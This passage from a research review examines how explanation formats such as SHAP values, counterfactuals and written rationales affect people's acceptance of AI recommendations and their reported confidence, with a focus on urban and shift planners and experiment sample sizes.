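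For example, suppose researchers randomly choose half of a group of planners and tell them that a site can take 200 dwellings, then tell the other half that it can take 300. If the two halves start from similar estimates and settle on averages of 230 and 267, their decisions differ by 37 dwellings while the advice differed by 100, so the pass-through is 0.37. As in any randomised comparison, what the planners would have chosen anyway cancels out.

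In the pension experiment, the overall pass-through was also about 0.37. It was 0.324 without a rationale and 0.412 with one, but the difference of 0.089 was not statistically significant (p = 0.179). The published standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.22 for that difference, so the rationale may have had no effect or may have increased the advice's influence by as much as two-thirds. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment could have missed smaller effects.

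This rationale discussed diversification and the balance between stability and return. It may also have added little because participants already had the table of returns and risks that the AI had used. Similarly, a planner learns little from reading that a scheme "balances density with access". A rationale that pointed out a fact she had missed might influence her more.

Most participants followed the advice partway, whether or not they saw a rationale. About 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation, on average about half the way. An experiment that recorded only exact agreement would have missed most of these changes.

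*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes a 2023 experiment that tested feature attributions, which show the factors that mattered to the AI. Adding them did not significantly increase adherence compared with showing the AI's suggestion alone. The paper offers several possible reasons. Participants may already have been following the suggestion about as often as they were going to. The explanation was also basic, and people making a long series of tiring decisions may have decided early on whether to use it or ignore it. Several participants commented that the listed factors did not seem physiologically plausible, which may be why the factors did not sway them.

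### One format against another

Haag also compared how different types of explanation affect accuracy. Relative to AI advice without an explanation, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions (interval 0.02 to 0.19), 0.07 for examples of similar cases (−0.14 to 0.27), and −0.02 for counterfactuals (−0.26 to 0.21). Only the effect of feature attributions is significantly different from zero. The data are too imprecise to rank the types of explanation, because the intervals overlap widely and a direct test found no significant difference among the types (p = 0.49).

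The house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues comes closer to measuring acceptance. According to the methods section, the researchers randomly assigned each of the 236 participants to a single format, which made four groups of about 59 people to compare. Only the tasks changed from one part to the next. The abstract instead describes a within-subjects design, in which each person would see every format.

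Participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, first estimated 20 house prices with the AI's prediction in view. They then estimated 20 more without it, and learned the true price after each house. The counterfactuals showed changes that would have lowered the predicted price by €50,000. Finally, participants saw the details of 30 more houses and chose whether they or the AI should estimate each price. The paper's term for choosing the AI is "demonstrated trust". Errors reduced a score that determined each person's chance of winning a £50 gift card.

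When all the details of a house were visible, participants in the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than those who had received no explanations (p < 0.01). Participants who had seen SHAP scores or point (single-value) counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the group without explanations.

The estimated effect of the intervals is suspiciously large. The coefficient of 3.989 implies that someone who would otherwise choose the AI half the time would choose it about 98% of the time with intervals. Coefficients of this size often arise when many people make the same choice in nearly every trial, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

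Demonstrated trust also differs slightly from accepting a recommendation, because participants chose whether to delegate the decision to the AI before they saw its estimate for that house. Their choice was more like a planning manager's choice of which applications to send through PlanAssist than an officer's decision whether to sign its draft.

The experiment also does not establish that intervals work better than point counterfactuals. Röber and colleagues compared each format with no explanation, and in such comparisons one format can reach statistical significance while another misses it, even if the two hardly differ. For the first 20 houses, errors on the paper's rescaled measure were smaller than in the group without explanations by 0.164 with intervals, 0.123 with point counterfactuals and 0.097 with SHAP scores. Only the reduction with intervals was significant, but the three formats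 did not differ significantly from one another. The abstract's claim that intervals are clearly superior to the other formats goes further than these results.

The effect of format on delegation also depended on what participants knew. For half of the last 30 houses, participants could not see three of the ten features. For those houses, every group chose the AI more than half the time, and the format made no significant difference. People who know that they lack facts may hand over the decision whatever explanations they have seen. Planners, however, often have facts from site visits that the model lacks.

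Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the use of similar past cases in more detail, but they didn't test acceptance. In *Comparables XAI*, they asked 330 online participants to estimate house prices or software developers' salaries. One group saw similar cases with known values. Two other groups also saw simple linear calculations that related those cases to the one in question. The last group could follow each adjustment step by step and see how the AI's prediction changed at every step.

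In one example from the paper, a similar house had sold for $600,000. Reducing its living area to match the house in question lowers the value by $76,800, improving its condition adds $2,800, and moving it nearer the city centre adds $44,800, giving an estimate of about $571,000. A valuer would probably question adding $44,800 for a move of only 0.05 miles (about 80 metres), but she couldn't if she saw only the final estimate.

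Participants with the step-by-step version made significantly smaller errors than the other groups, whose results were similar to one another. So the details within a format can matter. But all the groups saw comparable cases, and none received a prediction alone. Zhang and colleagues also measured the accuracy and width of people's estimates, not how often people followed the AI.

They then interviewed five property professionals, whose work is closer to planning. All five were willing to try AI tools. One would not trust a prediction without an explanation, and another wanted comparable properties with adjustments because valuers already work that way. A third objected that the hypothetical houses between steps have no real market price.

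Healthcare professionals in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), a qualitative study of cardiovascular care, favoured SHAP as the default because they could read its bar charts quickly. They valued counterfactuals for doubtful or high-stakes predictions, but many found them too complex and slow for routine use. Stated preferences may not affect behaviour, however. Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* valued explanations but did not accept significantly more advice when they had them.

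### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they count different behaviours as acceptance. These include matching a prediction, moving halfway towards a recommended portfolio and letting an AI estimate a price, and an explanation could affect one without affecting the others. The studies also differ in the circumstances in which people receive the advice.

The AI's accuracy affects how much an explanation can change people's acceptance of its recommendations. People who have seen a system do well may follow nearly all its recommendations without an explanation, and an explanation may not restore the trust of people who have seen it fail often. Röber and colleagues used a model of middling accuracy so that participants would not choose it every time. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, people followed the AI more often on the census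 cases than on the student cases, where it was less accurate. The two sets of cases may differ in other ways, so accuracy is only one possible cause. Haag could not test whether accuracy explains the differences among experiments, because most did not report suitable measures or varied too little.

Explanations may have the most influence on moderately difficult tasks, where people know enough to judge a reason but not enough to be sure of the answer. On easy tasks, people already know what they want to do, while on very hard ones they may defer to the AI with or without reasons, as participants did when Röber and colleagues hid some of the houses' features. This pattern would fit the house-price results, but no experiment here varied difficulty across the whole range.

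What people believe also affects how they respond to a recommendation. In the pension experiment, 27% of participants believed that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who believed this wrongly moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. Participants reported this belief after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice. The rationale did not appear to change this pattern.

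An explanation can also give experts a reason to reject advice. The prescribers who doubted the listed factors could judge them in a way that most online participants could not. Such rejections could cancel out the cases in which a good explanation persuades someone, leaving no effect on average.

Presentation can vary as much within a format as between formats. Röber and colleagues randomly showed explanations as sentences, tables or graphics. After they accounted for this, intervals still had an advantage over no explanation. In the study of comparable cases, participants' errors fell when they saw two cases instead of one, but rose when they saw four instead of three. Some students who tried the same display in a preliminary study found the step-by-step tables overwhelming. After a few practice cases, one student was convinced by the adjusted prices and felt too lazy to open the details.

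Haag interprets the mixed results through cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the form of the information suits the task. On this view, categories such as "counterfactual" and "attribution" are too broad to predict an effect. A permit officer deciding whether to allow an extension may need only the factor that counted most against it, while a planner deciding how many dwellings to allow may find it more useful to see a range within which the recommendation holds. Haag included only experiments with choices between two options, so the pooled results apply to tasks like the permit officer's but don't show what would help a planner decide the number of dwellings.

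## What do explanations do to the confidence people report?

People report more confidence in their answers when they can consult an AI, even one that is often wrong. The added effect of an explanation is less clear, because few experimenters have varied the explanation and recorded confidence in the same study. Their results suggest that confidence depends partly on how an explanation is presented, and that a chart can make people more confident than text does. Most participants were lay people.

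### Measuring confidence

Some experimenters ask people how sure they are of their own decision, and others ask how sure they are that the system is right, which is closer to trust. A planner might answer both questions similarly when she follows the system, but her answers will differ when she overrules it, so two studies of "confidence" may not be comparable.

Many experimenters ask for a confidence rating before the advice and again after it. The change in rating is easy to misread if the planner has switched sides. Suppose a planner is 70% sure that the council should grant permission, but after the AI recommends refusal, she is 60% sure that it should refuse. Her rating has fallen by only 10 points, but her confidence in granting permission has fallen by 30 points, from 70% to 40%.

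Confidence is well calibrated when it matches how often people are right. Of the decisions that a planner is 80% sure of, about 80% should turn out to be correct. The simplest check is a subtraction:

overconfidence = average confidence − percentage of decisions that are correct

A group that reports 85% confidence and is right 70% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If a new explanation format raises confidence to 90% without changing accuracy, the gap widens to 20 points. If it also raises accuracy to 75%, the gap stays at 15 points, and the extra confidence is justified.

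Average confidence can hide large errors. Suppose a planner makes 100 decisions. She is 90% sure of 50 of them and gets 30 right (60%), and she is 50% sure of the other 50 and gets 40 right (80%). She is 30 points overconfident in the first group and 30 points underconfident in the second, but these errors cancel out, so she looks perfectly calibrated, with average confidence and accuracy both at 70%. If she checked the decisions she was least sure of, she would be checking the group with fewer mistakes. Researchers therefore often group decisions by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy.

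These calculations need confidence ratings given as percentages. A rating of 5 out of 7 can't be compared directly with an accuracy rate, although researchers can still test whether people give higher ratings when they are right. Researchers also need to know which decisions were right, and planning applications rarely have a known correct answer. A council could ask officers how likely an inspector would be to uphold each refusal, then compare their answers with the appeal results, but this would cover only the refusals that applicants appeal.

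### Technique and presentation

One online experiment varied the type of explanation independently of how it was presented. Participants judged people's risk of obesity or of reoffending and could revise their answers after seeing an AI's prediction. Some saw a feature attribution, some a counterfactual, and some a rule (for example, that the AI predicts obesity for people who seldom exercise and have a family history of it). Each explanation came as either a graphic or text, and a control group received no explanation.

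The way an explanation was presented mainly affected confidence, which was higher with graphics. The experimenters suspected that charts look complicated and so suggest that more work went into them. This effect may be weaker for planners, who read maps and charts every day. The type of explanation mainly affected comprehension. Participants who read rules as text were the most precise in naming the factors the AI had used, and rated their own understanding highest.

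The experimenters treated a change in participants' confidence as a sign of trust in the AI. This change was moderately correlated with how often people followed the AI's prediction (0.43 for reoffending and 0.49 for obesity), accounting for roughly a fifth of the variation. People given counterfactual explanations followed the AI more often when they read them as text, even though graphics generally produced higher confidence.

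The finding about graphics is tentative, because questionnaires at the end of the experiment showed no difference in trust among the formats, and the experimenters tried only one graphic design for rules and one for counterfactuals. Self-reports like these are a poor guide to whether an explanation has worked. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were unrelated to how well they had understood the model, and some people in the control group did not seem to notice that they had received no explanation.

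Another experiment compared two kinds of counterfactual from the point of view of the people a decision affects. Participants who saw a range of changes that would have altered the outcome were more confident in their answers than those who saw a single change. They also understood the model better, so the extra confidence had some basis. The way the counterfactual was presented influenced how much confidence rose, but not how much understanding improved, which fits the first experiment's finding that presentation can affect confidence separately from comprehension. However, Röber and colleagues found no such gain in understanding when people learned from interval counterfactuals about house prices.

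A third experiment gives a more specific reason for concern about feature attribution. People judged fairly well how sure they should be of the information an explanation contained, but were overconfident about what they inferred beyond it. They made this mistake most with the explanations they found easiest to understand, including lists of feature importance. A planner who sees "density +16" for the Mill Road clinic site could easily conclude that the site would lose 16 points if density fell to the level of a typical site. It would lose 20, because the site also gains points from the combination of density and travel time. She would probably be as sure of her mistaken conclusion as of the number on the screen.

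### Confidence when an AI is available

The effect of having an AI at all is better documented. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, who answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A classic example asks how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if five machines take five minutes to make five. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five minutes.

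In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. It always included a short rationale. Participants consulted it on just over half the puzzles. At the end, they rated their overall confidence from 0 to 100.

People who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right and reported 65.3% confidence. People with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, an average of about 51%. Their confidence was 77.0%. If we read the confidence ratings as the share of puzzles people thought they had got right, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and confidence by about 12, so overconfidence grew from about 20 points to 26.

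Confidence hardly changed with how often the chatbot was wrong. Each extra wrong answer from the chatbot should have lowered a participant's score by about 5.6 percentage points on average (71.0 minus 31.5, divided by seven), but confidence fell by only 1.1 points. That fall was not significantly different from zero, and the 95% interval rules out a fall of more than about 3 points.

In the third experiment, 450 people rated their confidence after each puzzle. Their confidence averaged 82.2% on puzzles where the chatbot was available and 77.5% on a single puzzle where it was not. Confidence did not differ significantly between puzzles the chatbot got right and those it got wrong, but people's accuracy was 74.4% when it was right and 37.7% when it was wrong. They were therefore overconfident by roughly 8 and 44 points, respectively.

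People seem to have reported about the level of confidence that a reliable assistant would deserve. The mistake is understandable, since few would expect a chatbot to be wrong half the time, and a planning tool with that record would presumably not stay in use for long. With a more accurate tool, average overconfidence could be much smaller, but planners would still be too sure of the recommendations that were wrong.

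Shaw and Nave varied access to AI and did not compare explanation formats. Because the chatbot gave reasons with every answer, their results can't show how much of the extra confidence came from the answer and how much from the reasons. The results can help a council decide whether to introduce a tool such as PlanAssist, but not whether the tool should present its reasons as a list, a counterfactual or prose.

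*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar effect among people who were allowed not to answer. They almost never declined to answer when AI advice was available. In the next experiment, AI advice nearly doubled reported confidence among participants with no money at stake, and still raised it strongly among those with money at stake. For a planning officer, saying "I don't know" often means visiting the site or asking the applicant for another drawing, and an officer who feels sure too early may do neither.

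The confidence an AI expresses may also affect how confident people feel. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which participants' confidence in their own judgement followed the AI's expressed confidence. Those who had worked with a confident AI remained more confident after they stopped using it, and feedback during the task reduced the effect but did not remove it. This makes explanation formats harder to compare. If a site is described as "clearly suitable" in a written rationale but not in a SHAP chart, planners may feel more confident with the rationale because of the word "clearly" rather than the format. If the same planners try both formats in turn, confidence gained from the first may also affect their ratings of the second.

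### Narratives added to SHAP output

A language model can turn SHAP values into prose, which might help planners who dislike charts. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested such narratives on forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. The researchers used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of non-expert readers and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The same models had written the narratives, and the study did not measure human confidence.

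In one test, the models had to predict whether a forecast would rise, fall or stay about the same if its most influential inputs changed. Their average confidence was 3.97 out of 5 with SHAP values alone and 4.00 with a narrative as well. Lukassen and colleagues describe this as a ceiling, meaning that ratings were already too high for a narrative to raise them. The averages were about a point below the maximum, so the models must have tended to avoid the top of the scale. Either way, the test gives little information about whether narratives raise confidence.

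In two other tests, confidence had more room to change. The models were given SHAP values and error statistics, and estimated how far off each forecast was. In the first test, adding a narrative moved average confidence from 3.81 to 3.92, not a significant change. In the second, confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right narrative, and 3.90 with a narrative written for a different week. Accuracy hardly changed. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that adding text raises confidence, whatever the text says. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than their conclusion suggests, since the increase with the wrong narrative narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

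The largest effect appeared when the researchers corrupted the inputs, which made the forecasts unreliable. The models recognised 30% of the bad forecasts without a narrative but only 15% with one, because the narratives described the corrupted data as if it made sense. Average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 3.9, and the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people would be even more susceptible to fluent text. They might be, but an officer can skip a paragraph that a language model would process in full, and she may know things about the case that the text leaves out. Researchers could easily try the mismatched narrative with planners by giving some officers the draft reasons for their own case and others the reasons for a similar case, with the address changed. If both groups became equally confident, their confidence could not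 have come from the content of the reasons.

### Whether a planner's confidence is worth raising

Planners have more reason than most people to want confidence, because they have to defend their advice in public. Deelstra counts defending choices "that leave a physical trace" in public as part of the profession, alongside analysis. A planning officer may have to explain a recommendation to a committee in front of residents, or justify a refusal to an inspector a year later. If she doubts advice that is sound, a forceful objector may talk her out of it, or she may delay the case by asking for another report.

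Explanations could help planners defend their decisions. People who used computer-generated maps of related ideas liked the layouts but felt unable to defend decisions based on them, because they couldn't explain how the software had arranged the maps. This was a serious problem when they had to report to a supervisor or when funding depended on the decision. A planner who is given a score of 78 for Mill Road without an explanation is in much the same position.

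Confidence can also help a manager decide which cases need a second look, provided that people are less confident when they are wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, they were slightly less confident when wrong. A 10-point rise in confidence went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer, which is the difference between a 50% chance of being right and a chance of about 55%. With perfect calibration, the chance would have risen to 60%. A manager who reviewed only the low-confidence cases would catch some errors but miss many that people had made confidently.

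The argument against using confidence as a measure of success is that it can rise for reasons unrelated to the quality of the decision, such as a chart or an AI's assertive tone. Haag's meta-analysis found that adding an explanation to a prediction improves performance only slightly, so a format that makes people much more confident will usually make them more overconfident too. If a supplier reports only that officers "feel more confident" with its tool, the tool may be making them overconfident.

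A good explanation should sometimes lower confidence. A planner who learns from a counterfactual that a site only just passed ought to become less sure of it. For the group that was 85% confident and 70% correct, a format that lowered confidence to 75% without changing accuracy would cut overconfidence from 15 points to 5. But in any survey that asked officers how confident they felt, it would score lower than the format that raised confidence to 90%.

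The committee needs an officer who can give reasons and answer questions about them, and researchers can test that directly. They could take away the AI's text, have someone playing a sceptical councillor question the officer, and ask independent planners to mark her answers without knowing which format she had used. An officer who had absorbed only the tone of a rationale would probably struggle with follow-up questions, even if she had reported high confidence.

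## What has been found when the users are planners?

No published experiment appears to have tested planning professionals on the same recommendations in three formats: predictions alone, predictions with feature attributions, and predictions with counterfactuals. Röber and colleagues compared all three, but with online workers estimating house prices. Eshraghi and colleagues produced SHAP values and counterfactuals for the same kind of city block, but did not test them on planners.

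The evidence from planners consists of a small experiment with hospital staff, a trial of a design tool, a survey at a manufacturer, and older tests of planning software. Only the hospital experiment varied the explanation and measured how much of the advice people accepted.

### Shift planners with and without reasons

The preprint *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* reports this experiment, which involved 16 staff at one hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who draw up shift plans. The other four were registered nurses with little experience of planning shifts. The paper does not name the hospital or specify whether it is public.

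Participants looked at a shift plan for a ward of 22 nurses with invented names. Next to it, a prototype listed six suggested changes, such as giving a nurse the day off when the forecast showed too many staff on her shift. Participants accepted or declined each one. Everyone did this once with the suggestions alone and once with a short reason under each, in random order.

The prototype used AI to forecast care demand and staff absences, but it produced its suggestions with fixed rules. It added up penalties for overstaffing, understaffing and breaches of working-time limits, tried changing one shift at a time, and suggested the changes that reduced the total. The reason given for each suggestion was the penalty it reduced most, for example "reduction of overstaffing". This is a very short but faithful written rationale. The experiment did not test attributions or counterfactuals.

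Participants accepted an average of 4.44 of the six suggestions (74%) when the suggestions came without reasons and 4.50 (75%) when they came with them. Their confidence averaged 5.69 out of 7 without reasons and 5.75 with them. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.73 and p = 0.89), and questionnaires on trust and ease of use showed no significant difference either.

Most participants nevertheless liked the reasons. Eleven found them useful, and a few said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. One preferred the version without them ("Less is more"), and three did not notice them. Some of the praise may have been politeness, since an interviewer asked at least one participant directly whether the explanations had improved trust, and the participant answered only "Yes".

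Participants who were more confident accepted fewer suggestions, so confidence would have been a misleading sign of acceptance. The correlation was −0.67 when suggestions came without reasons and −0.35 when they came with them, although the two correlations did not differ significantly. A ward manager may both feel sure of her decision and decline a suggestion because she knows which nurses work well together.

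In another part of the study, the format of the forecasts did change participants' confidence. Participants saw the forecasts as a plain line or as a line inside a shaded band marking the range of likely values. Their confidence averaged 5.00 with the plain line and 3.94 with the band, a significant drop. When the band came with a comparison of earlier forecasts and actual outcomes, confidence averaged 4.44, which was not significantly different from either of the other averages.

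At least some of the drop in confidence probably came from confusion about the chart, because many participants misread the band. When the researchers asked which day was most uncertain, people often chose the day on which the band reached its highest point, not the day on which it was widest. An on-screen note explaining the band did not solve the problem. Even participants who understood the band wondered what to do with the information, though one planner suggested keeping spare staff available when the absence forecast was uncertain.

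### Reassurance or quicker checking

Participants also wore glasses that recorded where they looked. When the suggestions came with reasons, the median share of looking time spent on the list of suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Both changes were significant.

The paper interprets the reasons as a "reassurance cue", meaning that participants felt reassured when they saw that a suggestion had a reason, and checked the plan less, without weighing the reason itself. Psychologists have found that even an empty justification can have this effect. The effect would be worrying here, because a planner has to look at the plan to notice that a change leaves two inexperienced nurses alone on a night shift.

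But the eye-tracking results have more ordinary explanations. The reasons added text to the list, so anyone who read them would spend more time there. Shares of looking time also add up to 100%, so a larger share for the list leaves less for everything else. Participants spent about 162 seconds on average looking at the three main areas of the screen in both versions. Average time on the plan itself fell from 124 to 104 seconds, but the paper does not treat the changes in absolute time as reliable.

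The reasons may also have made checking faster. A planner who reads "reduction of overstaffing" can look at the staff count above that day's column, while a planner given no reason may have to search the whole plan to work out what the change is for. The paper's results section also suggests that the reasons reduced the need to check the plan by eye.

If the reasons had reassured people, we might expect them to become more confident or accept more suggestions, but they did neither. This counts somewhat against the paper's interpretation but doesn't refute it, because reassured people could have reached their usual confidence with less checking. The reasons can't have reassured the three people who never noticed them.

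Researchers could separate the two interpretations by adding some harmful suggestions and giving some planners an empty reason, such as "this change improves the plan". If people only need reassurance, the empty reason should reduce checking as much as a real one, and planners should accept more harmful suggestions. If real reasons speed up checking, planners who receive them should catch at least as many harmful suggestions in less time. The hospital study reports no test with deliberately bad advice, so it can't show whether looking less at the plan led to worse decisions.

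### What the hospital result leaves open

A p-value of 0.73 means that a difference at least as large as the observed one would be common if the reasons had no effect. It does not mean that the effect is zero or has a 73% chance of being zero. With only 16 people, the data are compatible with effects large enough to matter to a hospital.

The paper does not report how much individual participants' totals varied between the two versions, so calculating a confidence interval requires assuming a correlation between the two totals. With a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the effect would run from about −0.8 to 0.9 suggestions out of six, or from −13 to 15 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.8, it would run from about −8 to 10 points. The reasons could therefore have raised or lowered acceptance by several points, but a very large effect, such as a rise from 74% to 95%, is unlikely.

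*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, followed 156 nurses at a university teaching hospital in Taiwan. Staff scheduled by hand for the first six months of 2023, then used an AI system that displayed SHAP values for each nurse's assignments for the next six. By the third month 148 nurses (95%) had adopted it, and average satisfaction rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. Because everyone could see the explanations, the study doesn't show whether they affected acceptance.

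In this study, nurses counted as adopting the system if they used it, whether or not they followed a particular recommendation. Most of them worked the shifts rather than planning them. Only 82 regularly looked at the SHAP explanations, so at least 66 nurses adopted the system without regularly looking at them. Nurses who used the explanations more were more satisfied (a correlation of 0.46), but this may be because satisfied nurses were more curious about the system.

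The schedules also became fairer. The least experienced nurses made up 27% of the staff but worked 42% of night shifts before the change and 27% afterwards. Shia and colleagues therefore can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of better schedules, because nurses who no longer work more than their share of nights have good reason to be satisfied even if they never read a SHAP chart.

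### Urban planners and a fairness tool

The closest study of urban planning is Lyu, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *IF-City*. Their tool, also called IF-City, helps planners redesign a neighbourhood so that its benefits are shared more equally among residents who want different amenities, such as parks, offices or museums. It estimates each resident's benefit from the floor area of nearby amenities, how far away they are, and how much that kind of resident values them. It then calculates an inequality index, which can be written as:

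inequality = Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² / (2n × b̄²)

Here bᵢ is the benefit to resident i, b̄ is the average benefit, and n is the number of residents. If one resident gains 100 points and another gains 300, the average is 200 and the index is (100² + 100²) / (2 × 2 × 200²) = 0.125. If both gain 200, the index is zero. The screen shows the index on a larger scale.

The tool offers several kinds of explanation. "Why" charts and maps show how much each group of residents and each location contributes to the inequality, much like a feature attribution. "Why not" lets planners compare two saved designs in detail. "What if" recalculates the index after a planner changes a building.

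"How to" searches for changes in floor area that would reduce inequality. Starting from the current design, the software estimates which permitted changes would lower the index most, applies them partially, and repeats until the improvement is very small. Planners can cap the total change in floor area or protect the benefits of a particular group. In one example, adding about 10,900 square metres of offices and 14,500 square metres of commercial space to a block would lower the index by 15. The tool also uses Shapley values to rank the blocks by how much they contribute to the improvement.

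A "how to" result is a counterfactual, because it shows what would have to change for the index to be lower, but it is also the recommendation itself. The study therefore did not compare a recommendation alone with one that had a counterfactual attached, like the one a planner would see for the clinic site on Mill Road.

Lyu and colleagues tested the tool with three urban planners, who had worked in China or Europe, and three urban designers with experience in the United States. All had 3 to 10 years' experience, and the paper does not say whether their employers were public. In individual two-hour sessions, they tried to improve a neighbourhood in the Bronx, New York, by cutting its inequality index from 95 to 60 or less and raising the average benefit from 190 to at least 220, while keeping population and total floor area within 10% of their original values.

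All six used the "why" displays to find out who was losing and where. Most preferred a simple chart of each group's benefit and a map that marked disadvantaged blocks in red. They tended to look for groups with low benefits and overlook those with high ones, even though a resident 100 points above the average adds as much to the index as one 100 points below. These simple displays helped people start, but didn't show how much each group contributed to the index. The inequality chart was harder but did show this, and one expert who studied it noticed that outdoor enthusiasts contributed most, because they were both well served and numerous.

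Hardly anyone used "why not". The experts checked a timeline to see whether the index was falling, but rarely compared the details of old and new designs. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people remembered their earlier designs, found inspecting many buildings tedious, or had too little time in a short session. A planner returning to a scheme after six months might need the comparison more.

All six began by editing buildings themselves. Four met the targets this way in 40 to 90 minutes. They then turned to the "how to" recommendations, and most wanted to see the details before following any. Two suspected that the calculations were too simple, since planning also involves matters such as street views and height limits. After carrying out the top few recommendations, all six judged them feasible and saw large falls in the index. They said they would rather use the feature than solve the problem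 by hand.

This is encouraging, but it was a formative study, which helps developers improve a tool by watching people use it. The study had no group without explanations, and it didn't count how many recommendations the experts accepted or rate how confident they were. Their change of attitude could have come from the explanations, from watching the index fall, or from relief after an hour of manual editing.

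The fall in the index was also weak evidence that the advice was good, because the software had chosen the changes to lower that index. The experts said fairness was not the first priority in planning and that environmental and economic effects mattered too. A recommendation could reduce inequality in the model but place an office block where no developer would build one.

Each block's stated contribution in the ranking also assumes that the planner makes every recommended change, but the experts made only the top few. The contributions shown on screen may not have matched what those changes achieved without the rest. A planner who spread a scheme over several budget years could run into the same problem.

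Unanimous approval from six people leaves a lot of uncertainty. Even with a random sample of six planners, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all planners who would approve would be 54% to 100%. These six were not a random sample, and people who agree to spend two hours testing a new tool may be more open to it than their colleagues.

### What planners say they want

The planners surveyed in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions* (Heider, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) were much firmer about needing explanations. The survey covered all 11 production planners for the German sites of a large private manufacturer. They decide the order of jobs in its factories, and their current software's plans need manual corrections every day. They answered 31 questions in a session with researchers from the company and a university.

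Six of the eleven planners said they would not trust a new schedule without additional information when repairing a schedule after a late delivery. Eight said the same about the more complex daily planning of future jobs. None required a full account of the algorithm to trust a repaired schedule. They would be satisfied with a description of the schedule, a good rating on the measures that mattered, and an explanation of that rating.

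The planners also wanted short explanations. Nine preferred information about the software's search to fit in a tooltip, the small box that appears when a user points at something. Eight chose tables as a suitable format, five chose bullet points and only two chose graphs. Eight wanted to know why a schedule that broke a constraint might still be worth choosing. But eight requested a detailed description of the algorithms, which would not fit in a tooltip. One planner suggested recording the full explanation for later use without displaying it.

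Heider and colleagues doubted that SHAP would suit this team. They judged from limited pilot tests, not survey results, that the planners would need extensive training to benefit from it, and the company had no time or budget for that. The reported answers do not compare attributions with counterfactuals, so they provide no evidence that the planners would have preferred a counterfactual.

*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reaction from three process experts, who were not planners, to explanations for the settings of a rock-crushing machine. The experts skipped the detailed attributions to find the recommendation, and one did not understand the section on SHAP values.

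The survey recorded what planners expected to do, which may differ from what they would do, as the hospital experiment suggests. The production planners said in earlier conversations that, without explanations, they would recheck every schedule or ignore the system. They might do so at first and stop if the schedules kept working, or they might continue because a bad schedule can stop a production line. The survey can't show which is more likely. Also, none of its respondents had to defend a plan to councillors or residents.

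### Earlier planning software

Planners were declining to use computer advice long before AI explanations such as SHAP values were available to them. Planning support systems are programs that help planners analyse land use and forecast development. In *Towards satisfying practitioners in using Planning Support Systems*, Russo, Lanzilotti and colleagues (2018) noted that planners had made little use of these systems despite more than two decades of work on them.

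The researchers asked six professional planners to carry out a land suitability analysis with three such programs. This analysis scores each piece of land for a purpose, such as housing, by combining several factors. The user chooses the weight of each factor, so she already knows part of the reason for a score. A trained model like the one that scored Mill Road learns its weights from data, and the user may never see them.

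The researchers had examined nine programs closely and rejected six because they took too long to get from the data to a result. The other three were quicker, but the planners still found them hard to use and not what they expected. An explanation is of little use to a planner who gives up before the program produces a recommendation.

Russo and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison by Vonk and Ligtenberg of two prototypes for sketching plans on a touch-sensitive table. Engineers developed one by conventional methods and the other in close collaboration with its users. Planners rejected the conventional prototype because it worked poorly and lacked functions they needed, but they were much more willing to accept the one developed with users. They were accepting a tool rather than its recommendations, and the two prototypes differed in many ways. Still, the comparison gives a council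 reason to fix awkward software before blaming the explanations.

In many of the older group trials, developers ran the program for the planners and explained its output in person, so the planners could ask questions and get answers suited to the case. A good result in such a trial may not last once the developer has left and the planner has only a bar chart as an explanation.

### How many planners an experiment would need

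Suppose researchers expect planners to accept 60% of recommendations without an explanation and want to detect a rise to 70% with one. They use the usual 5% two-sided test and want an 80% chance of a significant result if the rise is real, which statisticians call 80% power. If all decisions were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

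Here p₁ is 0.60, p₂ is 0.70 and p̄ is their average, 0.65. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The numerator is about 3.56 and the denominator is 0.01, so each format needs about 356 decisions.

Researchers would normally ask each planner to make several decisions, and these are not independent. Some planners accept most advice and others reject most of it, so a planner's twelfth decision adds less information than the first decision of someone new. If m is the number of decisions per planner and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same planner, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of:

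1 + (m − 1) × ρ

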